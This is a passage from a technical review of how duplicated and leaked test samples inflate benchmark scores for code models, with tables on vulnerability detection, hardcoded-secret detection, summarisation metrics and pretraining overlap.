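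Weighting and deletion give the same score for exact duplicates in a test set, provided that the model gives the same answer to each copy, but they can differ for near-duplicates. Suppose a test set contains four versions of a function and the model gets three right. The group contributes 0.75 with weighting, but either 1 or 0 with deletion, depending on which version the evaluators kept. Weighting uses the results for all four versions, so the score doesn't depend on that choice. For F1, evaluators apply the weights to the counts of true positives, false positives and false negatives before calculating precision and recall.

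Weighting doesn't fix leakage from cross-set duplicates. If a leaked test function has a weight of 1/4, the model may still recall its answer, and its group still counts as a full sample. Evaluators have to remove leaked samples from the clean score, which is equivalent to giving them a weight of zero. Reducing the weight of their training copies doesn't prevent memorisation either, because the model still trains on them in every epoch.

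Weighting also depends on grouping duplicates correctly. If the detector groups unrelated short functions through a chain of small similarities, each function will count for too little. Weights work best for in-train duplicates that vary slightly and for in-test duplicates, after the evaluators have separated the leaked samples from the clean ones.

### A drop that copies alone cannot explain

The abstract of the PrimeVul paper by Ding and colleagues reports that the seven-billion-parameter version of StarCoder2 had an F1 of 68.26% on BigVul and 3.09% on PrimeVul. BigVul has many copies and PrimeVul has been thoroughly deduplicated, but almost everything else about the two tests differs as well, so the 65-point difference is not a measure of how much copies inflate the score.

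Scores on PrimeVul depend partly on the training data. StarCoder2 had an F1 of 3.09% on PrimeVul when Ding and colleagues fine-tuned it on BigVul, and 18.05% when they fine-tuned it on PrimeVul's own training set. The four other open models in the comparison showed the same pattern. They scored between 63% and 67% when trained and tested on BigVul, 2% to 6% when trained on BigVul and tested on PrimeVul, and about 20% when trained and tested on PrimeVul.

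The remaining gap of 50 points has several possible causes besides copies:

- **Labels.** Only about 25% of the functions that BigVul marks as vulnerable really are, according to a manual check of a sample. The figures for PrimeVul's two labelling methods are 86% and 92%. BigVul marks every function that a security fix changed, so a model can do well by learning which functions such fixes tend to touch.
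- **Class balance.** Only 2.7% of the functions in PrimeVul's test set are vulnerable, and Ding and colleagues report a significantly higher share in BigVul. F1 depends heavily on this. A detector that catches 60% of vulnerable functions and wrongly flags 2% of harmless ones has an F1 of 67% if a tenth of the functions are vulnerable. If only 2.7% are, the same detector has an F1 of 52%.
- **Time.** PrimeVul's training set contains the oldest 80% of the samples and its test set the newest 10%, with all functions from one commit on the same side. BigVul's public split is random, so a model can train on later code than it is tested on.

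By a rough calculation, exact copies may explain only a small part of the gap. In BigVul, 12.7% of the vulnerable test functions have an identical copy in training. If StarCoder2 found all of them and its precision and recall were equal, removing them would lower its F1 by roughly 5 points, to about 64%. Removing near-duplicates and copies of harmless functions could lower it further. To isolate the effect of copies, Ding and colleagues would have had to remove them from BigVul without changing its labels, class balance or random split.

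All of these scores are out of date, since they describe small models from 2024 and earlier that looked at one function at a time. Lbath, Suri and colleagues (2026) drew on more than 50,000 sources in *SoK* and found that by October 2025 AI agents could discover, confirm and patch vulnerabilities in real software without human help. Within months, models with downloadable weights could discover and confirm them just as autonomously. The number of publicly disclosed vulnerabilities more than doubled in 2026.

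Tests on single functions are still hard. *Reva* (2026) describes a detector built on GLM-5.3-Flash, a current open-weight model, that correctly classified 66.2% of individual functions from PrimeVul's pairs in cross-validation, compared with 50% for guessing.

*Three Heads Are Better Than One* (2026) reports an F1 of 51.51% on PrimeVul for Vul-RAG, a method that retrieves relevant information to help the model decide. This score is probably not directly comparable with StarCoder2's older score of 18.05%. The paper also reports accuracy on pairs, so its test set probably has as many patched functions as vulnerable ones, and the change in class balance alone would raise F1.

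AI agents can search a whole codebase for the conditions that make a flaw exploitable, and they can run an attack to confirm it. Neither is possible in these tests, so a low score on isolated functions is poor evidence about how well current AI systems find vulnerabilities in real software.

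## Which metrics, tasks and models lose most

Removing copies cost VulRepair about three quarters of its score, but other models have lost much less, and at least one lost nothing. The formula from the previous section explains much of this variation:

inflation = *q* × (leaked score − clean score)

Leakage can inflate the scores of two evaluations by very different amounts even when they have the same share of leaked samples, *q*. The inflation is large when the model does much better on leaked samples than on clean ones, and that gap depends on the metric, the task and the model.

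### Names and strings fall furthest

Allamanis made the oldest systematic measurements. He trained a small neural language model to predict the next token in JavaScript files, using five random splits, and tested four published models on other tasks. In every case he scored the same trained model with and without the test examples that duplicated training examples.

| Model | Metric | With copies | Without copies | Fall, as % of score with copies |
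|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small language model | Accuracy, all tokens | 55.1% | 49.1% | 11% |
| Small language model | Accuracy, identifiers | 17.7% | 8.6% | 51% |
| Small language model | MRR, all tokens | 0.710 | 0.674 | 5% |
| Small language model | MRR, identifiers | 0.224 | 0.136 | 39% |
| code2vec (names Java methods) | F1 | 51.0% | 44.7% | 12% |
| JsNice (names variables) | Accuracy | 55.0% | 34.4% | 37% |
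| PHOG (completes code) | Accuracy, types | 75.7% | 71.8% | 5% |
| PHOG | Accuracy, values | 77.8% | 71.2% | 8% |
| PHOG | Accuracy, identifiers | 61.4% | 48.9% | 20% |
| PHOG | Accuracy, strings | 43.9% | 25.6% | 42% |
| Docstring model (writes documentation) | BLEU | 13.9 | 12.3 | 11% |

The paper's two headline claims, "up to 50% worse" and inflated by "up to 100%", both come from the second row. The two identifier accuracies in that row, 17.7 and 8.6, differ by 9.1 points, which is 51% of the higher score and 106% of the lower one.

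The language model, JsNice and PHOG all used the same collection of JavaScript files, yet their losses range from 5% to 51%. The largest losses are for identifiers and strings, which Allamanis attributes to their rarity. A model can often guess a closing bracket in a file it has never seen, but it has little chance of guessing an unusual variable name or an error message unless a copy of the file was in its training data.

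Leaked test samples inflate a score more when the model's clean accuracy is low. Suppose 10% of the test samples are leaked and a model gets 90% of those right for every type of token. If its clean accuracy is 70% on brackets and keywords, the leaked samples raise that to 72%. If its clean accuracy is 10% on names, they raise it to 18%. The gain for names is four times as large in points, and relative to clean accuracy it is 80%, compared with about 3% for brackets and keywords.

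The effect on identifiers might be larger in a current model. Allamanis's language model could output only the 10,000 most common tokens, so it could never reproduce a rarer name, even from a file it had trained on. He counted every token outside those 10,000 as an error. Current models build names from smaller pieces, so they don't have this limit.

Even on the same task, the size of the decline depends on the metric. The language model's accuracy on all tokens fell by 11%, but its mean reciprocal rank fell by only 5%, because a correct token that drops from first place to second still counts for half a point under that metric. Perplexity rose from 7.5 to 9.4 for all tokens and from 55 to 76 for identifiers.

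### Exact match and BLEU

Exact match tends to fall more than BLEU because it gives no partial credit. Suppose a correct answer has 20 tokens, and a model gets each token right 99% of the time on leaked samples and 95% of the time on clean ones. If the errors are independent, the chance of a perfect answer is 0.99²⁰, or 82%, on leaked samples and 0.95²⁰, or 36%, on clean ones. BLEU-4 is roughly the per-token probability to the power of 2.5, because it averages over runs of one to four tokens, so it falls only from about 98 to 88.

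*On the Reliability and Explainability of Language Models for Program Generation* (2023) reports both metrics. It compares scores on 12 datasets for translating, repairing, reviewing and generating code, before and after removing every test sample whose input had a BLEU similarity above 0.6 to some training input. This threshold is much looser than those usually used for near-duplicates, so the drops in score also reflect the removal of samples that were merely similar. The table shows five of the CodeT5+ results, with BLEU converted to a scale of 0 to 100.

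| Dataset | Task | Test samples removed | Exact match | BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C#2Java | Translation | 61% | 70.6% → 53.1% | 93 → 91 |
| Java2C# | Translation | 60% | 63.9% → 42.0% | 93 → 89 |
| Bugs2Fix, short functions | Repair | 63% | 18.4% → 14.8% | 75 → 76 |
| Ovirt, medium functions | Code review | 86% | 20.0% → 14.2% | 77 → 71 |
| Concode | Generation | 25% | 21.9% → 18.4% | 59 → 56 |

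BLEU barely changes for repair because a repaired function is mostly the same as the buggy one. On the longer functions in Bugs2Fix, CodeT5+ returned its input unchanged 35% of the time. Those answers scored zero on exact match but high on BLEU, which helps explain why the model had a BLEU of 85 there but an exact match of 7.8%.

Two code review datasets are exceptions. On one, CodeT5+'s exact match fell only from 7.3% to 7.0% while its BLEU fell from 72 to 66. On the other, removing the similar samples raised the exact match of a second model, CodeReviewer, from 11.8% to 12.6%. An unusual kind of duplicate may be partly responsible. In each dataset, more than 20% of the test inputs were identical to a training input, but the expected answers often differed, perhaps because the dataset makers had removed only samples in which both the input and the answer matched. A model that recalls the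 training answer to such an input is likely to be wrong.

BLEU is not a safe choice for summaries either. *On the Evaluation of Neural Code Summarization* (2021) compares six versions of BLEU on TL-CodeSum, a Java dataset, before and after deduplication removed 26% of the test samples. The score of CodeNN, an early summarisation model, fell by 21% with one version and 72% with another, for the same summaries.

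Five of the six BLEU versions average the scores of individual summaries, so the weighted-average formula applies to them. The formula gives CodeNN a score of 81 to 83 on the removed samples with all five versions, while its scores on the remaining samples range from 7 to 41. Every version of BLEU gives the maximum score to a recalled summary that matches the reference word for word. The versions differ in how they score poor summaries, and those that score them higher make the inflation look smaller. The highest-scoring of the five gave high scores because of a software bug that left out fractions equal to zero.

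Deduplication tends to lower exact match more than BLEU, especially in tasks such as repair, where a wrong answer still earns a high BLEU score. *Extending Source Code Pre-Trained Language Models to Summarise Decompiled Binaries* (2023) also reports that deduplication greatly reduced exact match for summaries of decompiled code (discussed below).

### How class balance shifts F1 and MCC

For yes-or-no tasks, removing copies can change the score even if the model does no better on copies than on other samples. This happens when most of the copies are in one class, because removing them changes the proportion of positive samples in the test set.

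The table shows a hypothetical detector's scores after half of either class is removed from a test set of 200 vulnerable and 800 harmless functions. The detector catches 80% of the vulnerable functions and clears 90% of the harmless ones, whether or not they have copies. Balanced accuracy is the average of those two percentages.

| Test set | Vulnerable share | F1 | MCC | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
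| All 1,000 functions | 20% | 0.73 | 0.66 | 0.85 |
| Half the vulnerable functions removed | 11% | 0.62 | 0.58 | 0.85 |
| Half the harmless functions removed | 33% | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.85 |

In the second row, F1 falls by 11 points even with no memorisation. In the third row, it rises by 7 points, which could hide real inflation of the same size.

In *Performance metrics in machine learning*, Baygin, Dogan and Tuncer (2026) calculated how class balance changes the scores of a classifier whose true-positive and true-negative rates stay fixed. As the share of positive samples fell from 50% to 0.1%, F1 fell from 0.842 to 0.016 and MCC from 0.704 to 0.074, while balanced accuracy stayed at 0.85. MCC therefore also depends on class balance, although people often recommend it for unbalanced data. According to *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (2024), F1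 keeps rising as positive samples become more common, whereas MCC is lower when they are either very rare or very common.

Larson and Leach found that deduplication raised the largest class's share of the MaleVis malware image test set from 12.9% to 29.4% and left some malware families with no test images. On another dataset, Virus-MNIST, accuracy fell by about 5 points but macro-F1 fell by 15. Macro-F1 is the plain average of the F1 scores for each class, so a family with a handful of images counts as much as one with thousands.

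Evaluators can check whether a change in class balance lowered F1 by reporting balanced accuracy and the number of samples in each class before and after deduplication. If F1 falls and balanced accuracy doesn't, class balance is the more likely cause. They can also weight the remaining samples so that each class has the same share as in the original test set.

### Hardcoded secrets

*From Data Leak to Secret Misses* (Soltaniani and Ghafari, 2026) studies how duplicates affect four types of model that detect hardcoded secrets. These are passwords, access keys and similar strings that developers have left in their code. Other tools can flag strings that look like secrets, but many of those are harmless, so the model has to judge from the surrounding code. Each sample consists of the 200 characters before the suspicious string and the 200 after it, without the string itself.

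The samples came from SecretBench, a collection of 97,479 candidate secrets from GitHub. Of these, 67,523 (69.3%) had surroundings identical to those of another sample. They formed 6,837 groups, so the duplication factor for exact copies alone was 62%. The near-duplicate detector from Allamanis's paper then flagged another 8.7% of the samples.

Training on the whole collection would have taken too long, so Soltaniani and Ghafari kept only the samples in seven object-oriented languages. This left 23,352 samples, of which 59.0% were in groups of exact duplicates. The groups averaged 21 samples each. The results below therefore come from a dataset with somewhat less duplication than the 69.3% given earlier.

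The researchers compared three scenarios, each with five folds, meaning that they repeated the training and testing with five different test sets and averaged the scores:

- **Mixed:** the models train and test on all 23,352 samples.
- **Near duplicate:** the models train and test on 10,226 samples, with one sample from each group of exact duplicates and all the near-duplicates.
- **Unique:** the models train on the exact and near-duplicates, plus any unique samples outside the test set, and are tested only on unique samples.

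Two of the four models use GraphCodeBERT. Fine-tuning adjusts all the parameters in one, but only a small classifier on top of the frozen encoder in the other. The third model is an LSTM, an older kind of neural network that reads tokens in order, and the fourth is a random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees.

| Model | MCC, mixed | MCC, near duplicate | MCC, unique | Fall from mixed to unique |
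|---|---|---|---|---|
| GraphCodeBERT, fully fine-tuned | 0.97 | 0.92 | 0.90 | 7% |
| GraphCodeBERT, encoder frozen | 0.92 | 0.81 | 0.78 | 15% |
| LSTM | 0.92 | 0.82 | 0.77 | 16% |
| Random forest | 0.89 | 0.77 | 0.65 | 27% |

These figures come from the paper's result tables. Its text gives the random forest an MCC of 0.91 in the mixed scenario and 0.77 in the unique one, but the tables and introduction both give 0.89 and 0.65.

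Without copies, the random forest's recall fell from 86% to 56%, while its precision fell only from 96% to 85%. It missed nearly half of the secrets, but most of its alarms were still correct. A company relying on the mixed score would expect it to miss only about one secret in seven.

The drops in score don't measure inflation alone, because the training and test data both change between scenarios. The near duplicate scenario has less than half as much data as the mixed one, so some of the first drop could come from having fewer training samples. Unique samples may also be harder than copied ones for other reasons. Soltaniani and Ghafari could distinguish these causes by scoring the mixed-scenario models separately on the leaked and clean samples in each fold.

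The change in class balance explains little of the first fall. Secrets made up 13.4% of the samples before exact deduplication and 15.1% after. At the random forest's original error rates, that change would have raised its F1 by about 0.002.

Some leakage may also remain in the unique scenario. The paper describes a search for near-duplicates that covered only samples without an exact copy, so a "unique" test sample could differ by one name from 20 identical training samples. If so, the true drops are larger than those in the table.

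### Duplication and size of the fall in vulnerability datasets

Croft and colleagues studied four vulnerability datasets using LineVul, a detector that relies on CodeBERT. They searched for near-duplicates with Allamanis's tool, lowering the minimum size from 20 tokens to five because functions are shorter than files. They then read a sample of the duplicates from each dataset and found three main causes in the real-world code:

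- **Updated code.** Dataset makers collect several versions of the same project, so a function with a small update appears more than once.
- **Sets of similar functions.** A file may contain a series of functions with the same layout and slightly different jobs, such as one that starts a process and one that stops it.
- **Renamed functions.** Developers copy a function into another file and give it a new name.

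Two of the datasets have further causes of duplication. In D2A, each distinct function had 57 duplicates on average, partly because the dataset includes a function again for each line that its labelling tool flagged. Two of its six projects, FFmpeg and Libav, also share an origin. Juliet consists of artificial programs for testing security tools, and its makers produced many of them by slightly varying the same test case.

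Croft and colleagues trained LineVul five times on each dataset and scored it with and without cross-set duplicates.

| Dataset | Samples with a copy | MCC with copies | MCC without copies | Fall in MCC | Fall in % |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Devign | 10% | 0.284 | 0.244 | 0.040 | 14% |
| BigVul | 17% | 0.830 | 0.829 | 0.001 | 0% |
| Juliet | 84% | 0.909 | 0.814 | 0.095 | 10% |
| D2A | 98% | 0.774 | 0.141 | 0.633 | 82% |

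More duplication does not reliably mean a larger fall in score. Devign has the fewest copies but loses a larger percentage of its score than Juliet, which has eight times its duplication rate. This is partly because Devign's score was low to begin with, and in absolute terms Juliet loses more than twice as much. BigVul has more copies than Devign but loses nothing.

The gap between leaked and clean scores explains these results better. LineVul does well on Juliet even without copies, probably because new test cases follow the same templates as the old ones, so memorizing copies adds little. On D2A, it finds 63% of the vulnerable functions with copies and 5% without them. That 5% may be imprecise, because only about 2% of D2A's functions had no copy and few of those are likely to be vulnerable.

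Croft and colleagues judged only 54% of BigVul's vulnerable labels to be accurate, so scores on it may still be untrustworthy. LineVul may predict the labels equally well on copied and new functions without having learned much about security.

Larson and Leach's malware images also show that the rate of copying poorly predicts how much accuracy falls. In Malimg, about a third of the test images had a near-duplicate in training, but accuracy fell by only half a point because the network still classified 99% of the images correctly without copies. In MOTIF, only about 20% had a near-duplicate, yet accuracy fell by 10.5 points.

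Within a single dataset, though, more leakage inflates scores more. *On the Evaluation of Neural Code Summarization* describes an experiment that added increasing numbers of training samples to a clean test set, and the scores of all five models rose with the share of copies. Evertz and colleagues leaked data on purpose and also found that inflation grew with the size of the leak.

Nobody can therefore correct a published score by subtracting a standard amount for the dataset's duplication rate. The rates also vary widely. *Out of Distribution, Out of Luck* (2025) reports that 7.5% of the pairs of vulnerable and fixed functions across seven vulnerability datasets were redundant, compared with 54% of the pairs in CVEFixes.

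### Whether larger models gain more from copies

Allamanis's results and those on SecretBench seem to conflict on whether larger models lose more when duplicates are removed. Allamanis varied the size of his language model by changing the length of its token vectors, keeping its design and data the same. The gap between its scores with and without duplicates widened as the model grew, and he concluded that it used the extra capacity to memorise duplicated code. On SecretBench, however, the largest model, the fully fine-tuned GraphCodeBERT, lost the least.

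The second comparison is weak evidence about the effect of size because the models also differ in pretraining and architecture. GraphCodeBERT was pretrained on 2.3 million functions before fine-tuning on SecretBench, whereas the LSTM and the random forest had no pretraining. Pretraining probably helped it classify unfamiliar code, which raises its score without duplicates and leaves less room for duplicates to inflate it. Its architecture also differs in that it uses information about how values pass from one variable to another.

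A ceiling effect also limits how much copies can inflate a score. MCC can't exceed 1, so a model that scores 0.90 on clean samples can gain at most 0.10 from copies, while the random forest, at 0.65, could gain up to 0.35. The scores in Allamanis's experiment were far from the maximum, so a larger model's extra memorisation could have its full effect on the score.

The two versions of GraphCodeBERT are more comparable because they have the same pretraining and encoder. The version with the frozen encoder adjusted far fewer parameters in fine-tuning but lost about twice as much. This comparison still doesn't isolate the effect of capacity, because freezing the encoder also prevents it from adapting to the task, which may have lowered the clean score for reasons unrelated to memorisation.

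Parameter count may be a poor measure of how much a model can memorise. A nearest-neighbour classifier has no trained parameters, but it stores the whole training set and gives each test sample the label of its closest match. On the five datasets where Larson and Leach's neural network lost accuracy, their nearest-neighbour classifier lost 17 to 34 points, while the network lost 4 to 11. A random forest with deep trees can also store individual samples, which may be why the random forest lost so much on SecretBench.

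*How Much Do Code Language Models Remember?* compares StarCoder2 models with 3, 7 and 15 billion parameters after fine-tuning on the same 20,000 Java files. The larger models had memorised more of their pretraining data, but the smaller ones were more likely to reproduce their fine-tuning data. The fine-tuning finding is the opposite of what Allamanis's result would suggest, although the study measured how often a model could continue a training sample word for word, not how much duplicates inflated a test score.

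Allamanis's evidence on capacity is cleaner because he changed only the size of the model. But his model was small and had no pretraining, so the result may not carry over to fine-tuned models. A direct test would fine-tune several sizes of one pretrained model on the same data, then compare the gap between leaked and clean scores at each size. The tests would need to be hard enough to keep the largest model well below a perfect score.

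### When copies change a ranking

Copies can put the wrong model first if the models differ in how well they recall. Suppose model B does better on clean samples and model A does better on leaked ones. A will have the higher overall score if:

*q* × (A's lead on leaked samples) > (1 − *q*) × (B's lead on clean samples)

If 10% of the samples are leaked, model A must lead model B by more than 9 points on those samples to make up for being 1 point behind on the rest. If half are leaked, a lead of just over 1 point is enough. Comparisons between models with similar scores are therefore least reliable on heavily duplicated datasets.

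Duplicates can change which model ranks first on TL-CodeSum. With a version of BLEU that pools all the summaries before calculating the score, Astattgru leads CodeNN 27.1 to 26.0 with copies included but trails 7.5 to 8.9 without them. With one unsmoothed version that averages over summaries, CodeNN leads 7.2 to 5.5 on clean samples, while Astattgru leads by an estimated 84 to 81 on the copies. CodeNN stays slightly ahead overall at the dataset's actual rate of copying, but Astattgru would overtake it if more than about 35% of the samples were copies.

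Duplicates particularly help models that retrieve examples. Rencos searches the training set for similar functions and uses them to generate a summary, so if a test function is also in the training set, Rencos finds the right summary there. Its score rose steeply as the experimenters added training samples to the test set. After deduplication, Rencos still had the highest score of the five models on TL-CodeSum, measured by a smoothed version of BLEU. It came third on Funcom, a dataset without exact duplicates.

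Some reversals in model rankings are too small to mean much. In *On the Reliability and Explainability of Language Models for Program Generation*, removing similar samples changed the order of CodeReviewer and CodeT5+ on four of the 12 datasets, but their scores afterwards were less than one point apart on all four. The paper gives no results for repeated training runs, and a different random seed might well have changed the order too. A different seed might well also have reversed UniXcoder's half-point lead over VulRepair before deduplication.

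Copies can mislead people who are choosing a model even when they don't change how the models rank. On SecretBench, full fine-tuning of GraphCodeBERT took about eight hours, and training with the frozen encoder took about one. With copies in the test set, full fine-tuning scores only 0.05 higher in MCC, a gain some teams would give up to save seven hours. On unique samples the difference is 0.12. Its lead over the random forest grows even more, from 0.08 to 0.25.

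## Copies the model met in pretraining

A fine-tuning dataset with no internal duplicates can still leak, because some of its test samples may have been in the base model's pretraining data. Some pretraining tasks make the model especially likely to recall those samples. CodeT5's developers pretrained it on CodeSearchNet partly by training it to generate comments from functions and functions from comments. When someone fine-tunes CodeT5 to summarise functions from Python-150, the test set includes functions whose comments the model may already have learned to write.

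### Measuring overlap between datasets

Hernández López and colleagues call this overlap inter-dataset duplication and measure it as a percentage of the fine-tuning dataset:

IDD = |*D* ∩ *P*| / |*D*| × 100%

*D* is the fine-tuning dataset and *P* is the pretraining dataset. The numerator is the number of samples in *D* that have at least one exact or near duplicate in *P*. Hernández López and colleagues removed comments from the code, then searched for duplicates using Allamanis's detector and his thresholds.

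With CodeSearchNet as *P*, the percentage was 22.8% for CodeTrans (about 12,000 pairs of matching Java and C# methods), 15.0% for Python-150 and 13.8% for TL-CodeSum. It was below 5% for Funcom and BigCloneBench. The percentages for the test sets alone, which determine how much a score can be inflated, were almost the same: 22.4% for CodeTrans, 14.8% for Python-150 and 13.6% for TL-CodeSum.

The samples that appear in both datasets make up more than a fifth of CodeTrans but less than 0.1% of CodeSearchNet, so the makers of a pretraining dataset could easily miss them.

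A match in the code also doesn't prove that the answer leaked. The CodeTrans task is to translate Java into C#, and CodeSearchNet has no C#. A model pretrained on CodeSearchNet could have trained on the Java methods in the CodeTrans test set but not on their C# translations.

### Pretraining with and without the overlap

Hernández López and colleagues tested whether the overlap raises scores by pretraining pairs of models on two sets of about 129,000 functions each. The sets shared 100,000 functions from CodeSearchNet and had the same mix of Java and Python. The leaky set added 29,000 functions that matched samples in the fine-tuning datasets, and the non-leaky set added 29,000 that matched none.

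The translation and summarisation experiments used an encoder-decoder with CodeT5's design, trained on CodeT5's task of converting between code and comments. The search experiments used an encoder with UniXcoder's design, trained to fill in hidden tokens. All the models were small and were pretrained for 20 epochs.

They then removed internal duplicates from the fine-tuning datasets and fine-tuned each model with ten random seeds. They scored both models in a pair on the same test samples, using only those with a copy in the leaky set, so the leaky model's lead can't be due to easier samples.

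With full fine-tuning, which adjusts every parameter, the leaky model had a higher average score in all four tests, but only two of the differences were statistically significant. On TL-CodeSum it scored a BLEU of 18.80 against 17.55, and in Python-150 search it had a mean reciprocal rank of 79.04 against 78.31 (on a scale of 0 to 100). The gaps for Python-150 summaries and CodeTrans were below 0.2 points.

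The effect on a full test score would be much smaller, because most test samples don't overlap. On TL-CodeSum, a gain of 1.25 points on 13.6% of the samples raises the full score by about 0.17 points. For code search, the increase is about 0.11 points.

Some individual answers look like recall. For a short Java method that reads a character, the leaky model produced a comment ending with advice to override the method in subclasses that support efficient single-character input. Nothing in the code implies that advice. But the wording comes from the standard documentation of Java's `Reader` class, which many projects copy, so the model could have learned it from other functions too.

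### How the fine-tuning method changes the effect

Full fine-tuning can overwrite what a network learned in pretraining, a problem known as catastrophic forgetting. Several cheaper methods leave most or all of the pretrained parameters unchanged, so they may also preserve memorised samples:

- **LoRA**, or low-rank adaptation, keeps each pretrained weight matrix *W* fixed and adds the product of two thin matrices, *B* and *A*, which are all that it trains. The network then uses *W* + *sBA*, where *s* is a fixed scaling factor. For a matrix of 768 by 768, Hernández López and colleagues' setting would train about 12,000 numbers instead of 590,000.
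- **Prefix tuning** trains a few vectors, 20 in this experiment, that the network processes as if they were extra tokens before the input. It adds them at every layer and leaves the original weights alone.
- **Layer freezing** fixes the layers nearest the input and trains the rest.

The table shows the scores on the overlapping test samples, with the leaky model's score before the non-leaky model's.

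| Task | Metric | Full fine-tuning | LoRA | Prefix tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeTrans, translation | BLEU | 87.56 / 87.41 | 83.21 / 82.25 | 70.02 / 58.77 |
| Python-150, summarisation | BLEU | 19.23 / 19.06 | 17.84 / 16.98 | 17.21 / 16.02 |
| TL-CodeSum, summarisation | BLEU | 18.80 / 17.55 | 14.61 / 13.86 | 14.10 / 13.15 |
| Python-150, search | MRR × 100 | 79.04 / 78.31 | 77.84 / 76.62 | 75.07 / 73.86 |

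All eight differences for LoRA and prefix tuning were significant. These methods also widened the gap in three of the four tasks. The exception was TL-CodeSum, where full fine-tuning produced the largest gap in points.

Hernández López and colleagues still describe the parameter-efficient methods as more vulnerable on TL-CodeSum, because the gap there was larger relative to the variation between seeds. They measured this with Cohen's *d*, which divides the difference in averages by the standard deviation. Cohen's *d* was 2.94 for full fine-tuning and 6.00 for prefix tuning. The higher value shows a more consistent advantage, but the number of points gained is the difference in averages itself.

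The 11-point gap on CodeTrans is by far the largest and would add about 2.5 points to the full test score. Neither model had any C# in pretraining, so the gap can't come from recalled translations. Prefix tuning left both models far worse at the task than full fine-tuning did, so familiarity with the Java code may have mattered more. The leaky set also included copies of CodeTrans's training samples, so the model pretrained on it may have been more familiar with the source projects in general. Scoring both models on the test samples without copies would show how much of the gap is specific to copied methods.

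The layer-freezing experiment on code search compared leaky and non-leaky models on both overlapping and non-overlapping test samples. Each additional frozen layer lowered the leaky model's score by 0.25 points on overlapping samples and 0.41 points on the others. The non-leaky model's score fell by 0.37 and 0.38 points, respectively. General familiarity with the projects would have slowed the leaky model's decline on both groups, so this result is better evidence that the model had retained the copied samples themselves.

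CodeBERT, GraphCodeBERT and UniXcoder, all pretrained on CodeSearchNet, showed a similar pattern. Their advantage on the overlapping samples grew as Hernández López and colleagues froze more layers, with correlations of 0.67, 0.80 and 0.91. For the non-leaky control model, the correlation was 0.16 and not significant. These correlations measure how steadily the advantage grew, not how large it was.

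On SecretBench, removing duplicates also lowered the score more for the version of GraphCodeBERT with a frozen encoder, but those duplicates were in the fine-tuning data.

These effects may differ in size for published models. Overlapping functions made up 22% of the leaky pretraining set but make up less than 0.5% of CodeSearchNet. A model pretrained on all of CodeSearchNet would also probably do better on new code.

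### When fine-tuning removes the advantage

In a later paper, *Contamination Means Overestimation?*, Yang, Lin and colleagues (2025) found no significant benefit from leaked samples after extensive fine-tuning. They pretrained RoBERTa, an encoder, and GPT-2, a decoder, from scratch on CodeSearchNet. They replaced some of the pretraining functions with test samples in four ways: only the inputs, only the answers, both as separate items, or both as pairs. They then fine-tuned the models on up to 100,000 samples for 50 epochs.

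None of the four kinds of leak significantly raised the scores for translation, code generation or summarisation. Without fine-tuning, however, GPT-2 did benefit from the paired samples. Its score for translating Java to C# was 34.8 with the leak and 21.0 without it, measured by CrystalBLEU, a version of BLEU that ignores very common runs of tokens. After full fine-tuning, both versions scored 30.9. Fine-tuning had greatly raised the clean model's score and apparently overwritten some of what the leaky model had memorised.

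Yang and colleagues also fine-tuned GPT-2 on only 500 samples. The leaky version's advantage held for about five epochs, then gradually disappeared. So a team that fine-tunes briefly on a small dataset has more reason to worry about pretraining overlap than one that trains for a long time on a large dataset.

Yang and colleagues' conclusion that leaks in pretraining data are not a practical concern for small fine-tuned models is too strong. On TL-CodeSum, their RoBERTa had a BLEU of 39.1 with the paired leak and 38.7 without it, which was not a significant difference. But Hernández López and colleagues found a significant gap on the same dataset with full fine-tuning.

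The pretraining task may explain the disagreement. Hernández López and colleagues' model was trained to write comments during pretraining, whereas RoBERTa was trained only to fill in hidden tokens and needed a new decoder. Duplication within TL-CodeSum may also contribute, since about a quarter of its test samples have a copy in the training set. Hernández López and colleagues removed these copies. If Yang and colleagues did not, their clean model could have learned many of the same answers during fine-tuning.

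People often use larger models without fine-tuning them. Yang and colleagues took samples from the pretraining data of two such models, LLaMA-33B and StarCoder, and made control versions by consistently renaming identifiers. When a model had trained on the input and answer together, it scored 6% to 22% higher on the original samples than on the renamed ones. Renaming can lower scores even without memorisation, by making code harder to understand, but this effect is unlikely to explain the whole gap, because similar renaming made no significant difference when only the input had leaked.

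### Leakage in 83 benchmarks

For *LessLeak-Bench*, Zhou and colleagues compared test problems with StarCoder pretraining samples, 1.7 trillion pairs in all. They counted a test problem as leaked if their manual check, described earlier, confirmed at least one match.

The average leakage was 4.8% for Python benchmarks, 2.8% for Java and 0.7% for C and C++. These averages give every benchmark equal weight, so one small benchmark can change them a lot. Without QuixBugs, which has 40 samples, the Python average would be 2.0%. The Java average would be 0.7% without BigCloneBench. About 1.4% of all samples in the 83 benchmarks had leaked.

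| Benchmark | Task | Leaked samples | Share | Likely source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| QuixBugs | Repair | 40 of 40 | 100% | A copy of the benchmark on GitHub |
| BigCloneBench | Clone detection | 508 of 912 | 55.7% | Almost all from one repository |
| BugsInPy | Repair | 55 of 501 | 11.0% | Six of the projects it draws on |
| CodeEditorBench, Python debugging | Editing | 38 of 356 | 10.7% | Solutions to LeetCode exercises |
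| SWE-Bench Verified | Fixing reported bugs | 53 of 500 | 10.6% | GitHub issues |

The BigCloneBench figure is for single code fragments, but the task is to judge pairs. If the test includes every pair of the 912 fragments, about 80% have at least one leaked fragment and 31% have two. The labels, which record whether the two fragments in a pair do the same thing, may not have leaked with them.

Zhou and colleagues used APPS, a set of programming problems, to measure how leaked problems affect scores. The seven-billion-parameter StarCoder solved 4.4% of the leaked problems on the first attempt and 0.9% of the others, a ratio of 4.9. The published percentages are consistent with the model solving six of 45 leaked problems, each in one of three attempts. The gap is unlikely to be due to chance, but its size is very uncertain.

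The leaked problems may also have been easier. Many of them matched repositories of solutions to LeetCode, a site where programmers practise for job interviews, while APPS also includes difficult competition problems. Zhou and colleagues had no version of StarCoder pretrained without the leaked problems, so, unlike Hernández López and colleagues, they couldn't separate the effect of difficulty from that of memorisation.

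Even if memorisation caused the whole gap, it would barely change the overall score. With 45 leaked problems in a test set of 5,000, the inflation would be about 0.03 points. The paper gives APPS a leakage rate of 10.8%, but 108 leaked problems out of 10,000 is 1.1%, so one of those figures is probably wrong. At 10.8%, the inflation would still be only about 0.4 points.

### Why the overlap rates differ

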